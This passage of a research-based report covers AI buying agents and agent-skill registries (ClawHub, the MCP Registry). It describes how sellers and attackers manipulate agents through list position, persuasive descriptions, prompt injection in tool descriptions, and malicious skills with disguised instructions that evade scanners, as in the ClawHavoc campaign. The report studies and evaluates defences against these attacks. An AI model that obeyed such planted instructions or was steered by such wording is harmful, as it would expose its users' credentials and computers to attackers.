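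|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, middle columns | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, left column | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, two right-hand columns | 7.9% | 42.6% |

With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales, while with Gemini 2.5 Flash it could charge only about 17% more. The effect of position remained when the agents received a plain text list instead of a page, and telling them to ignore position did little to reduce it.

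GPT-4.1 was tested in both studies, yet list position hardly affected it in the Microsoft market. Several differences could explain this. In the Microsoft test, it chose among three identical businesses and could question each one, while in the mock store it had to weigh eight different products at once.

No single position on the page was best for every model, and the best position could change when a model was updated. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version but the top row in its official release. Such an update could suddenly raise or lower a seller's sales even if the products and the page stayed the same.

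The labels give the store another way to steer agents. The store awards the "Overall Pick" label, so it could favour its own brands by giving them the label, without changing the ranking. The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen, but a seller could still benefit from advertising if it bought a place in the top row.

Sellers also gained by changing only their descriptions. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI model to rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by almost 24 points. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* found similar weaknesses in agents using a more realistic web shop, where prices, ratings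 and psychological nudges all shifted their choices substantially.

### Tests with newer models

Some of these biases have survived at least one generation of models. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report results for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a later presentation of the same project. A product's position still affected its chances of being chosen, in ways that varied by model. "Sponsored" labels still reduced those chances, and the store's endorsement still raised them. These results cover only the direction of each effect, so the effects may have become smaller.

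Other tests suggest that list position now matters less to capable models when they can see all the options together. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between two or three New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order changed. Five small open models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, so whoever ordered the list would control nearly all their bookings. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did not consistently pick the same position, although some still somewhat favoured the top or bottom of the list.

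More capable models chose more consistently, but they differed in what they bought. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged $393 from the same set of choices. A travel company that switched its agent from one model to another could therefore change which hotels were booked, even if the list of hotels stayed the same.

Sellers' claims now seem to mislead buying agents more than list position does. In the shopping tests of *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), changing a product's position hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. Adding claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced accuracy by 18.5% to 24.5% across all the models tested.

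Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such claims are worth. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% of the price of a pair of headphones, while a warning that only a few were left was worth 1.6%. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% to price-sensitive models.

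That is far less than the doubling of price that Allouah and colleagues found for a place in the top row. Differences between the tests could explain much of the gap, because a higher price is easy to spot between two otherwise equivalent products. Most of the models Buecheler and colleagues tested are also fairly old, and the value of a claim varied widely among them. The same expert recommendation was worth only 1.6% to Claude Sonnet.

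List order still affects recent models when they have to look up information piece by piece. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on questions about invented facts. The first page of search results held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was neutral. The models could search or open a document only three times before answering. Putting the misleading document above the correct one made nine of the models 7.6 to 66 percentage points more likely to give the wrong answer. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to tell whether the order affected it.

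When the researchers instead supplied all the evidence in full at the start, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten models. Opus 5 mostly went wrong by reading too little. It never gave the wrong answer after opening the correct document, but did 43% of the time when it hadn't opened that document. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave the wrong answer even after reading both sides. The experiment tested question answering, not shopping, but it gives some support for delivering competing proposals together.

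None of these newer tests varied when offers arrived, so they do not show whether the preference for the first proposal has shrunk. Early offers still influence agents in related experiments. In the simulated market in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced the opening offers of traders on the other side of the market, though they were free to ignore it.

Training may be able to correct such habits. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives the example of a selling agent that received similar opening bids from three buyers. Before training, it pursued the highest bidder and never discovered that another buyer could pay far more. After reinforcement learning that rewarded good outcomes, it treated the opening bids as uninformative and held out for a better price. It captured 84.7% of the possible gain from the sale, compared with 1.5% before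 training.

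## ClawHub: an open registry of agent skills

ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers. Publishers write the descriptions of their own skills, as the businesses did in Microsoft's simulated market. The risk is greater on ClawHub because a skill can give an attacker control of someone's computer. In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of skills for that purpose.

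*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces OpenClaw's history. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project. Users message it on WhatsApp or Telegram, and it carries out their instructions by running commands, editing files and using online services. After it was renamed OpenClaw in late January 2026, it gained 60,000 stars (public bookmarks) in four days on the code-sharing site GitHub. By March it had more stars than any other software project there. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation now looks after OpenClaw.

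OpenClaw runs with its owner's full access to the computer. It can ask for approval before certain actions, but most users set it to go ahead without asking, according to a Microsoft assessment cited in *ASTELD*. A malicious skill may therefore run unchecked once the agent has loaded it.

Each skill's instructions are in a file called SKILL.md. The agent first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and reads the rest when it judges the skill relevant to a request. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard in December. Several dozen products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). The same skill can therefore work in many agents, and its author can list it in several registries.

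According to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills in March 2026 to 65,175 on June 22. Growth averaged about 350 skills a day over those 91 days, then slowed to about 130 a day from June 22 to July 14, when the registry had 68,096.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

At the start of February 2026, a researcher at the security company Koi used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit every skill then on ClawHub. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), 341 of the 2,857 skills, or 12%, were malicious. All but six apparently came from one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

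To publish a skill, ClawHub required only a GitHub account at least a week old, far less than Apple requires of app developers. VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* attributes all 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which uploaded 677. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have forced the attackers to create many more accounts.

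Attackers disguised the skills as tools people were likely to want. Koi counted 111 for cryptocurrency, 57 for YouTube, and 29 with names similar to that of ClawHub's own software, meant to catch people who mistyped it. The documentation looked professional, but according to its instructions, users had to first install another program from a different website. That program was the malware, so the skills' own files could pass an antivirus scan.

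On Macs the program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats, documents and the keys to remote servers. The Windows version could record keystrokes. One of the six skills outside the main campaign was presented as a weather tool but sent its author the file where the agent stored its credentials.

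Published totals of malicious skills differ because they cover different sets of packages. On February 16 Koi raised its count from 341 to 824. The registry had by then grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell from 12% to just under 8%. VPN Central dates the figure of 1,184 to February 5, before Koi reached 824, which suggests that it isn't a later update of Koi's count. It covers packages that researchers linked to the 12 accounts, probably including some that ClawHub had already removed. None of these totals measures how many people installed the malware.

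Counts of malicious skills are lower when the standard of proof is stricter. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by February 3. They confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious, though they did not have time to check every skill their scanners had flagged. Eight of the 76 were still available when they published two days later. Of the confirmed skills, 91% combined harmful code with text meant to manipulate the agent, which could lead the agent to run code that a person would have refused.

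Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that people can inflate download counts, and they saw many malicious skills with high counts before ClawHub removed the skills. Neither they nor Koi show that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their counts. High counts would have helped the attackers, because users often take popularity as a sign that others have found a skill safe. A high count may also improve a skill's position in search results.

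### The checks ClawHub added

OpenClaw responded by scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a service that checks files against the findings of dozens of antivirus products. If VirusTotal has not seen a package before, an AI model analyses all of it and summarises what the package would do. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub automatically approves skills the model classifies as benign and blocks downloads of those it classifies as malicious. Suspicious skills stay available with a warning.

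ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily. Apple's experience with apps that became fraudulent after passing review shows why this is useful. But rescanning may not help if the harmful part is on another website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub's skills relied on code or instructions from outside addresses that nobody could verify in advance. The owner of such an address can change what it supplies at any time without changing the skill.

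OpenClaw acknowledged that the scans were "not a silver bullet". A skill that tells an agent in ordinary English to do something harmful may contain nothing that an antivirus product would recognise.

In June 2026 it described a broader check called ClawScan, which every new version of a skill must pass before publication. According to OpenClaw, three scanners examine the skill first:

- **Static analysis** searches the files for known risky patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords.
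- **VirusTotal** looks mainly for malware.
- **SkillSpector**, a tool from the chipmaker NVIDIA, considers what the skill's instructions would allow an agent to do.

An AI agent then weighs the three results, along with information about the skill's origin, and gives one verdict. Tencent has since contributed another scanner, according to OpenClaw's blog.

ClawHub also automatically bans publishers who upload known malware, according to IT Brief New Zealand. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* covers user reports, temporary holds, hidden listings and account bans. Its rules also prohibit manipulating search results or download figures, and publishing large numbers of low-effort listings. But a banned attacker can easily return if a replacement account needs to be only a week old.

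### How accurate the scanners are

Xiong and Zhang compared three of ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. This test is more informative than the figures Apple and Google publish, which count the apps they reject but not the bad ones they miss.

The researchers first looked at how often static analysis, VirusTotal and a scanner based on an AI model agreed. All three had given clear results for 61,990 of the skills listed in June. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%.

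*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) had found much the same in a snapshot of 67,453 skills from the end of May. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from only one of the three scanners, and 0.69% of all skills had flags from all three. The scanners agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners look for different problems. A tool designed to find known malware will often miss a skill that is dangerous because it gives an agent too much freedom. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that ClawScan rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 7%. But of the 25,504 skills that ClawScan rated suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%.

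Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were assessing their own organisations' tools. They also had no independent set of correct answers. ClawScan's verdicts come from an AI model that was given the scanners' results, so the verdicts cannot establish which scanner was right.

Xiong and Zhang therefore asked two experienced reviewers to read 180 skills without seeing any scanner results. Each reviewer judged the skills independently, and the two then discussed the cases where they differed. They decided that 69 of the 180 skills needed attention. The researchers weighted these results to represent a pool of 276 skills.

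| Scanner | Skills needing attention that it flagged (sensitivity) | Its flags that the reviewers agreed with | Acceptable skills that it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 61.06% | 67.40% | 81.28% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% | 84.54% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% | 95.38% |

Using all three scanners together would have helped little. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills needed attention. If ClawHub had acted on a flag from any scanner, it would have caught about 70 of them, or 65%, compared with 61% for the AI model alone. It would also have wrongly flagged about 52 of the 169 acceptable skills, while the AI model alone wrongly flagged about 32.

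The reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that a person should look at, including risks to privacy or money, so many of the 107 were probably not malicious. VirusTotal looks mainly for malware, so its low score partly reflects this broad definition, and its sensitivity to actual malware could be much higher.

The test also covered only 276 of the 61,990 skills. Xiong and Zhang wanted the reviewers to read exactly the same files as the scanners, so they used only skills that still matched a public archive from March 20. This excluded every skill published or updated after that date. They apply their rates only to the 276 skills, and ClawHub's checks have changed since many of them appeared.

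ClawHub may not block a skill even when a check recognises a problem with it. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), Saha, Faghih and Feizi built a local copy of ClawHub's checks and tested it on 94 skills containing openly malicious instructions. The copy rated none of them clean, but it rated about 32% only suspicious, and ClawHub's policy would have left those available with a warning. When the researchers disguised the instructions, 36.5% to 100% of the skills avoided a block, depending on the method.

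The warnings may also lose their effect through overuse, since ClawScan rated 37.8% of all skills suspicious in the May snapshot. Most people in Akhawe and Felt's study heeded browser warnings about malware, but those warnings were rarer.

ClawHub's users give little feedback that could help identify bad skills. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of the skills had neither a star nor a comment, and fewer than 2% had any comments. About 85% of the skills they could analyse contained text associated with sensitive actions, such as running commands or using the network. They identified this text with simple pattern matching, so a match doesn't necessarily mean that the skill performs the action.

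Xiong and Zhang also tested whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and the number of versions, predicted which skills would still be on ClawHub in July. None did so consistently. Among skills from before the March cutoff, the more popular ones were more likely to disappear, though a skill can disappear for reasons unrelated to safety.

### A comparison with another marketplace

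*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh et al., 2026) compared ClawHub with skillsmp, another skill marketplace. The researchers analysed 2,362 skills from ClawHub and 3,947 from skillsmp between late July and late August. An AI model read each skill's files, and the researchers ran almost all of them in an isolated environment to see what the skills did.

The study measured intent and risk separately. A skill with no malicious purpose can still be risky, for example if it gives an agent access to private files and a way to send them elsewhere.

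| Measure | ClawHub | skillsmp |
|---|---|---|
| Skills with signs of malicious intent | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Skills that carry risk, whatever their intent | 65.6% | 39.0% |
| Lists of approved tools that understate what the skill can do | 88% | 31% |

The two marketplaces have different policies on checking skills. According to its documentation, skillsmp scans skills automatically when someone installs them. Pandey and colleagues found no documented requirement for ClawHub to review skills before publication. This conflicts with OpenClaw's June description of ClawScan, perhaps because they relied on older documentation. They did not test either marketplace's checks or conclude which worked better.

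The figures do not support a firm comparison between ClawHub and skillsmp. Among the first 862 ClawHub skills the researchers examined, 6.3% showed malicious intent, almost the same rate as on skillsmp. The rate fell to 3.6% only when they added more skills. They also left out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone used. The higher risk on ClawHub could simply mean that more of its skills perform actions, while more of those on skillsmp contain only written guidance.

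A search for malicious skills would miss most of the risky ones. Across both marketplaces, 1,621 skills posed a high or critical risk, and four in five of those showed no malicious intent. The researchers read 140 randomly chosen skills from the benign group in full and found no hidden threats, so most of the risky skills seem to be legitimate but powerful tools. Blocking them would remove useful software, but leaving them unrestricted would give an attacker more to exploit.

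A list of each skill's permissions could help users decide whether to install it, as it does with phone apps. The skill format lets authors list the tools that a skill may use without asking, but the skill can still use other tools. Only about 13% of skills with readable settings listed any tools. Nothing checks these lists against the skill's files, so neither users nor routers can rely on them.

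Estimates of the share of ClawHub skills that are malicious range from 0.3% to about 17%. The security company Bitdefender estimated about 17% in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks. Koi found 12% in its first audit, Snyk confirmed about 2%, and ClawScan rated 0.3% malicious in May. ClawHub's checks may have contributed to the decline, but the studies used different definitions and the registry grew more than twentyfold between Koi's audit and the May snapshot. Pandey and colleagues' figure of 3.6% also came after ClawScan's 0.3%, so the estimates do not fall steadily over time.

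Attacks on people who use skills have continued. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, a campaign that ran throughout July 2026 reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. It stole login keys and other credentials from developers' computers, though not necessarily through ClawHub.

### Downloads and search rank

A skill that passes the checks still has to appear near the top of the search results to attract many users. Saha and colleagues studied how easily a publisher could influence its position. They modelled ClawHub's ranking with this score:

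score = text match + vector match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Text match measures how well the words of a skill fit the words of the search. Vector match compares their meanings, much as Drexler proposed for matching tasks to services. The last term rewards popularity. With natural logarithms, it has these values:

| Downloads | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 |
| 579 | 0.51 |
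| 10,000 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 |

Each additional download adds less to a skill's score than the one before. A skill with 100,000 downloads has about 170 times as many as one with 579, but its advantage is only 0.41. A publisher could make up part of that gap by changing the text, because an increase of 0.08 in either kind of match has the same effect as multiplying a skill's downloads by about 2.7, for example from 579 to nearly 1,600.

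Under this formula, fake downloads would help new skills most. Ten would add 0.19 to a new skill's score but almost nothing to the score of a skill that already had 579 downloads. A registry could stop attackers from promoting new listings with a few fake downloads by ignoring downloads until a skill had reached some minimum number.

Saha and colleagues took 100 real skills in five categories, such as travel and tax, and changed only the text of the SKILL.md file. When the altered skill had 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, it outscored the original 74% of the time.

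In another test, altered skills with no downloads won 94% of comparisons at launch against the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. After an hour they won only 40%, presumably because the genuine skills had begun to collect downloads. Popularity therefore gives established skills some protection against copies, but less if the attacker can buy or fake downloads.

In a separate test, the researchers ranked skills by vector match alone. An altered skill had only about 20 competitors, and it reached the top ten 80% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. It reached the top three 56% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance, which is a more telling result.

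These tests probably make manipulation look somewhat easier than it is on the live site. The researchers used their own model of ClawHub's ranking formula, and the real ranking may differ or change. They also searched for broad terms such as "travel", while real users often search for something more specific. Even so, the altered text did not improve the skills, so all of their gains in rank came from manipulation.

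### How wording affects an agent's choice

After a search returns several skills, the agent usually decides which one to use. Saha and colleagues tested whether wording influences this choice as well. They gave an agent pairs of skills that were identical except for one added sentence in the description. They ran 2,000 trials on each of four models, including GPT-5.

The agents chose the version with the added sentence over the original 77.6% of the time. Exaggerated claims and assertive wording had the strongest effects, but claims that a skill was secure or well maintained also helped. All four models chose the altered versions more often than the originals.

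With only two options, the agents had little else to base their decision on. In a real search, they might see skills with different functions, so a single sentence could matter less. But the test is still relevant because copies of popular skills are common enough on ClawHub. Koi found dozens of near-identical malicious listings for the same kinds of tool.

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect for tools that models can call, such as a calculator or a search function. With the right edits to a tool's description, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model used it more than ten times as often as the same tool with its original description. Two of the researchers also worked on the ClawHub study, so the findings are not fully independent.

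A separate study, *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models on sets of tools that did the same job. Some models kept choosing one supplier, while others favoured tools listed earlier. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's name and description matched the request. This rewards suppliers for matching their wording to likely requests, as ClawHub's ranking does, so a single rewrite could help a skill both rank higher and be chosen by a model.

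The same study tried a simple remedy in which a model first picked out the tools that could do the job, and the system then chose among them at random. This reduced the bias, and the system still completed most tasks. The method works well if the remaining tools are equally good, but otherwise it chooses a poor tool as often as an excellent one. It could also reward suppliers for listing the same tool many times, since each copy would get another chance of selection, so a registry would have to remove duplicates first.

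Defences against more aggressive manipulation have had less success. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested one defence that trains models to ignore planted instructions and another that tries to detect those instructions before a model reads them. Neither was sufficient against their attack. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulation in the Microsoft market, so a better model may protect better than an added filter, at least against known tricks.

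A more direct solution would be to rank skills by how well they perform. Saha and colleagues recommend basing selection on evidence instead of self-description, but they did not test a way to do this. This may be difficult, since brief tests of agents barely improved the rankings in AgentSearchBench. Skills are somewhat easier to test because the registry has a copy of their files, although a skill that relies on an outside service can still change after the test.

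### ClawHub's power over publishers and researchers

A few skills attract much of the demand on ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang report that its listings had received about 62 million downloads by June. The top 10% of skills accounted for 46.93% of them, and the top 1% for 21.36%. The less popular half accounted for just under 19%. Some of this concentration may reflect quality or age, since older skills have had more time to collect downloads. But if ClawHub's ranking counts downloads, as the researchers assume in their model, popular skills will also attract more users because they are already popular.

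ClawHub has much less power over suppliers than Apple or Amazon does. In May 2026 it had about 64,000 skills, while two other marketplaces, Skills.sh and LobeHub, had 91,000 and 288,000, according to Saha and colleagues. Because the format is an open standard, a publisher can list the same skill in all three. Users can also copy a skill from its author's own page. Publishers that ClawHub excludes, including attackers, therefore have other ways to reach people. ClawHub's share of all installations is unknown, and so is the share that its checks cover.

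ClawHub still has to make decisions about its own registry that go beyond detecting malware. Koc and colleagues describe a browser automation skill that ClawScan rated malicious because it promoted ways to get past websites' bot defences, though it did not necessarily threaten the person who installed it. ClawScan also rated a skill from a known OpenClaw maintainer suspicious because it did not properly disclose that people could control it through Telegram. Both decisions seem defensible, but they depend on ClawHub's view of what is acceptable, as Apple's decisions about content depend on Apple's.

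ClawHub also controls the information that outsiders need to judge it. While Xiong and Zhang were doing their study, the public archive of skill files became inaccessible, and the site stopped showing the text of users' comments, displaying only the number on each skill. Xiong and Zhang give no reason for either change. They could continue because they had saved a copy of the archive in March, but they could test the scanners on only a few skills, partly because they had no newer copy.

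OpenClaw has since released its own dataset, which Koc and colleagues published in June. It contains the text of 67,453 skills, with passwords and similar details removed, and the results from each scanner. Some of the skills are ones that people have confirmed to be malicious, but the first version does not identify them. Outside researchers can use the dataset to measure how often the scanners disagree, but they would have to review the skills themselves to find out how many malicious ones each scanner misses.

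## The MCP Registry: one shared list with many indexes built on it

To offer a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a developer writes an MCP server, a program that provides one or more tools, such as sending an email or querying a database. An AI application connects to the server, reads each tool's name and description, and lets its model choose which to use. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and ChatGPT's apps now use it too.

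ClawHub stores, scans and ranks skills on one site, but MCP splits these jobs among several organisations. The official MCP Registry holds basic facts about each server. Independent catalogues can copy its list, add their own checks and rank the results. The registry opened in September 2025. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked it for 89 days as it grew from 3,510 servers in April 2026 to 18,966 in July. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 21,643 servers by August.

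Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. A working group within the MCP project runs the registry and sets the format of its entries, according to Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*. The registry's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub, and PulseMCP, which runs its own catalogue. The maintainers still call the registry a preview and warn that they may reset its data.

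### What the registry checks

Each registry entry gives a server's name, description, location and instructions for running it. The code stays elsewhere, usually with a package host such as npm or on the developer's machine. Bharti found that descriptions are limited to 100 characters, which leaves little room for the persuasive wording that worked on ClawHub. But a model also reads the tool descriptions that a server sends after it connects, and the registry does not store those.

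Publishers must prove that they control the name they use. A developer whose GitHub account is "maria" can publish under *io.github.maria* after logging in to GitHub. The owner of example.com can publish under *com.example* after adding a record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. About 72% of names are based on GitHub accounts. Publishers must also verify that they own the package an entry points to, according to Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026).

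The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and broken servers. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they keep servers that are poorly made, have security vulnerabilities or duplicate others. They tell users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

The maintainers leave security scanning to package hosts and catalogues, and ranking to catalogues alone. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* says that AI applications should query a catalogue instead of the official registry. Catalogues can be much stricter than the official registry about what they list. GitHub (2025), for example, launched its own with a curated selection. A publisher may therefore be in the official registry but missing from the catalogue its customers use.

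### Agent cards and the Agent Name Service

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different companies communicate. Each agent has an agent card, a file that the agent's owner usually puts at a standard address on the owner's website. The card lists the agent's skills, how to reach it and how to log in. A digital signature can show who issued the card, but not whether the agent has the listed skills.

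The Agent Name Service, another 2025 proposal, is modelled on the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. An agent's name would include its provider, capability and version. A registration authority would check the applicant, and a certificate authority would then issue a certificate. Other agents could look up the name and verify the certificate before connecting. Revoking the certificate would cut the agent off from all agents that check certificates, a stronger sanction than removing a listing.

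| System | Who can refuse a listing | Who ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Its maintainers, who can also remove entries later | Nobody |
| MCP catalogues | Each catalogue's operator | Each catalogue's operator |
| A2A agent cards | Nobody, though a web host could take the site down | Nobody |
| Agent Name Service | The registration authority | Nobody |

An agent card or a name helps only someone who already knows where to look or what to ask for. Anyone who just wants a good accounting agent still needs a catalogue to find and rank the candidates.

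### Whether open protocols weaken platforms

A group of economists and computer scientists at Microsoft Research argued in early 2026 that agents could weaken platforms such as Amazon, Expedia and OpenTable. These companies benefit from the effort it takes to deal with an unfamiliar business. Someone may stay with their tax preparer, for instance, to avoid explaining their finances to a new one. An assistant with access to those finances could send the details to many preparers' agents at once. Customers would then depend less on platforms, which would have to compete harder on fees.

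The researchers describe two possible outcomes. In "agentic walled gardens", a few companies give assistants away but restrict which agents those assistants can deal with, much as app stores do. In an open "web of agents", any agent can join and trade with any other. The researchers do not predict which will win. They accept that platforms would still be useful for finding suppliers, vetting them and settling disputes. They also expect businesses to pay for better rankings if one discovery service dominates, even on an open web.

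The history of the web gives reason to doubt that open protocols prevent concentration. Anyone could publish a website, yet Google came to dominate search. An open protocol lets suppliers enter a market, but buyers still need a way to find them.

MCP needs an index at least as much as the web did. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) extracted 1.3 million tools from the code of public servers and grouped them by function. It found 18 tools just for sending email through Gmail, and about 74% of tools had at least 20 alternatives. With so many substitutes, users would hardly notice if a catalogue left one supplier out, so most suppliers have little bargaining power.

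Starting a rival index is easier than it was in web search, because anyone can download the official list for free. But having the list is not enough to attract users, since Bing indexes most of the web and still has few. The official list is also far from complete. In August, about 17,000 of its entries pointed to a GitHub repository (a project's online folder of code), while Tang and colleagues found 124,267 distinct projects across 17 catalogues, so the list probably covers no more than a seventh of them. Catalogues must find the rest themselves, and some block automated copying of what they collect. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 155 possible directories and excluded 13 for this reason, including PulseMCP, even though it backs the open registry.

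Users could also come to favour one catalogue because it is better. When Tang and colleagues grouped candidate tools by function instead of putting them in a flat list, all four models they tested completed more tasks. When there were many tools to choose from, grouping them raised one measure of success by up to 12 percentage points.

The comparison with search engines is weakest on users' habits. Few people try a second search engine, but an assistant could easily query five catalogues for every request, which could keep catalogues competitive. However, the assistant's developer decides which catalogues it queries, and users may be as slow to change assistants as they are to change search engines. Concentration therefore seems more likely among assistants than among catalogues.

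### Duplicates, dead links and weak security

The 17 catalogues that Tang and colleagues studied had 414,733 listings. Of these, 368,754 led to usable public code, but they came from only 124,267 projects, so each project appeared about three times on average. The share of listings that led to usable code varied widely between catalogues. It was about 94% on Glama and about 0.4% (57 of 15,049) on AgentForge. This count excluded servers without public code, so a listing left out of it could still lead to a working server.

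Many servers have been abandoned or were never meant to last. Kraishan found that 2,548 entries in the official registry, about 15% of those with a GitHub link, pointed to a repository that no longer existed. In July 2026, Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 640 live servers on the internet, and 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days. Some of these may have been brief tests or only temporarily offline.

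Security is often poor, mostly through carelessness. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers in the official registry and found apparent high-severity weaknesses in 11.1%. He checked 294 of the findings by hand and only 56% were real, which reduced his estimate of affected servers to about 7.6%. The most common problem was servers accepting network connections without proper access controls. The number of GitHub stars a project had bore almost no relation to how many weaknesses it had.

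Kraishan also searched tool descriptions for hidden instructions to the model and found none. The scanner could recognise only fairly obvious wording, so it may have missed subtler attacks. Even so, the result is very different from those of the ClawHub audits.

Some servers put advertisements in their results. Pouryousef and colleagues found evidence of advertising on 579 (0.57%) of 101,363 servers that answered without a login. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit label, and the destination was hidden in 65% of their links. A model could therefore recommend a product when nothing in its input shows that the placement was paid for. The server's own operator had placed nearly all the ads that the researchers could trace, so rules for advertising networks would not cover most of the ads. The researchers propose a standard label within MCP, which an application could show to the user regardless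 of what the model writes.

### What identity checks prevent

The official registry's checks make direct impersonation difficult, because an attacker cannot publish under a bank's web domain without gaining control of it. The attacker can still choose a similar name, although the registry's terms prohibit listings that falsely imply a connection with another company.

The checks do not show whether a verified publisher's tool is safe. A GitHub account costs nothing, and the attackers on ClawHub needed only 12. Verification does help after an attack, because maintainers can look for everything else published under the same name.

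Account names can also change hands, because GitHub lets anyone register the name of a deleted account after 90 days. In mid-2025, before the official registry opened, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) studied four catalogues that link to code stored elsewhere. It found 212 listings whose owners' account names were free for anyone to take. Another 304 were vulnerable because their owners had renamed their accounts, leaving the old names available. An attacker who took one of these names could put a malicious server at the address in the listing. The attacker could presumably also pass the official registry's check, since it tests who controls the account now.

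A server can also change while its name stays the same. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found 370 that had moved to a different internet host. He thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor users' software could have distinguished them from a takeover. He recommends that applications ask users for consent again when a server's host changes.

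### Whether a delisted server disappears

When the maintainers remove a server, they mark it as "deleted", but its details usually remain available to anyone who queries the registry. Catalogues keep their own copies of the list. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* advises them to keep each server's status up to date but does not require them to drop deleted servers, so a server removed from the official registry can stay in these catalogues.

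No published study has measured how often this happens. The closest evidence comes from Li and Gao, who found 1,379 dead links in the four catalogues, mostly to servers that their owners had deleted. The share ranged from 0.14% in PulseMCP to nearly 7% in mcp.so. The official "deleted" mark, which did not exist then, should make updating easier for catalogues that check it.

Removals also seem to be rare. Of the 19,099 server names that Bharti saw in the official registry over 89 days, only 133 were missing at the end. Some of those may have disappeared for reasons unrelated to safety.

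Splitting the index across several catalogues weakens delisting as a sanction. If the catalogues behind 60% of a harmful server's installs drop it, the other 40% can continue through the catalogues that still list it. The split also protects legitimate suppliers, because one operator's mistake or commercial dispute doesn't remove them from every catalogue.

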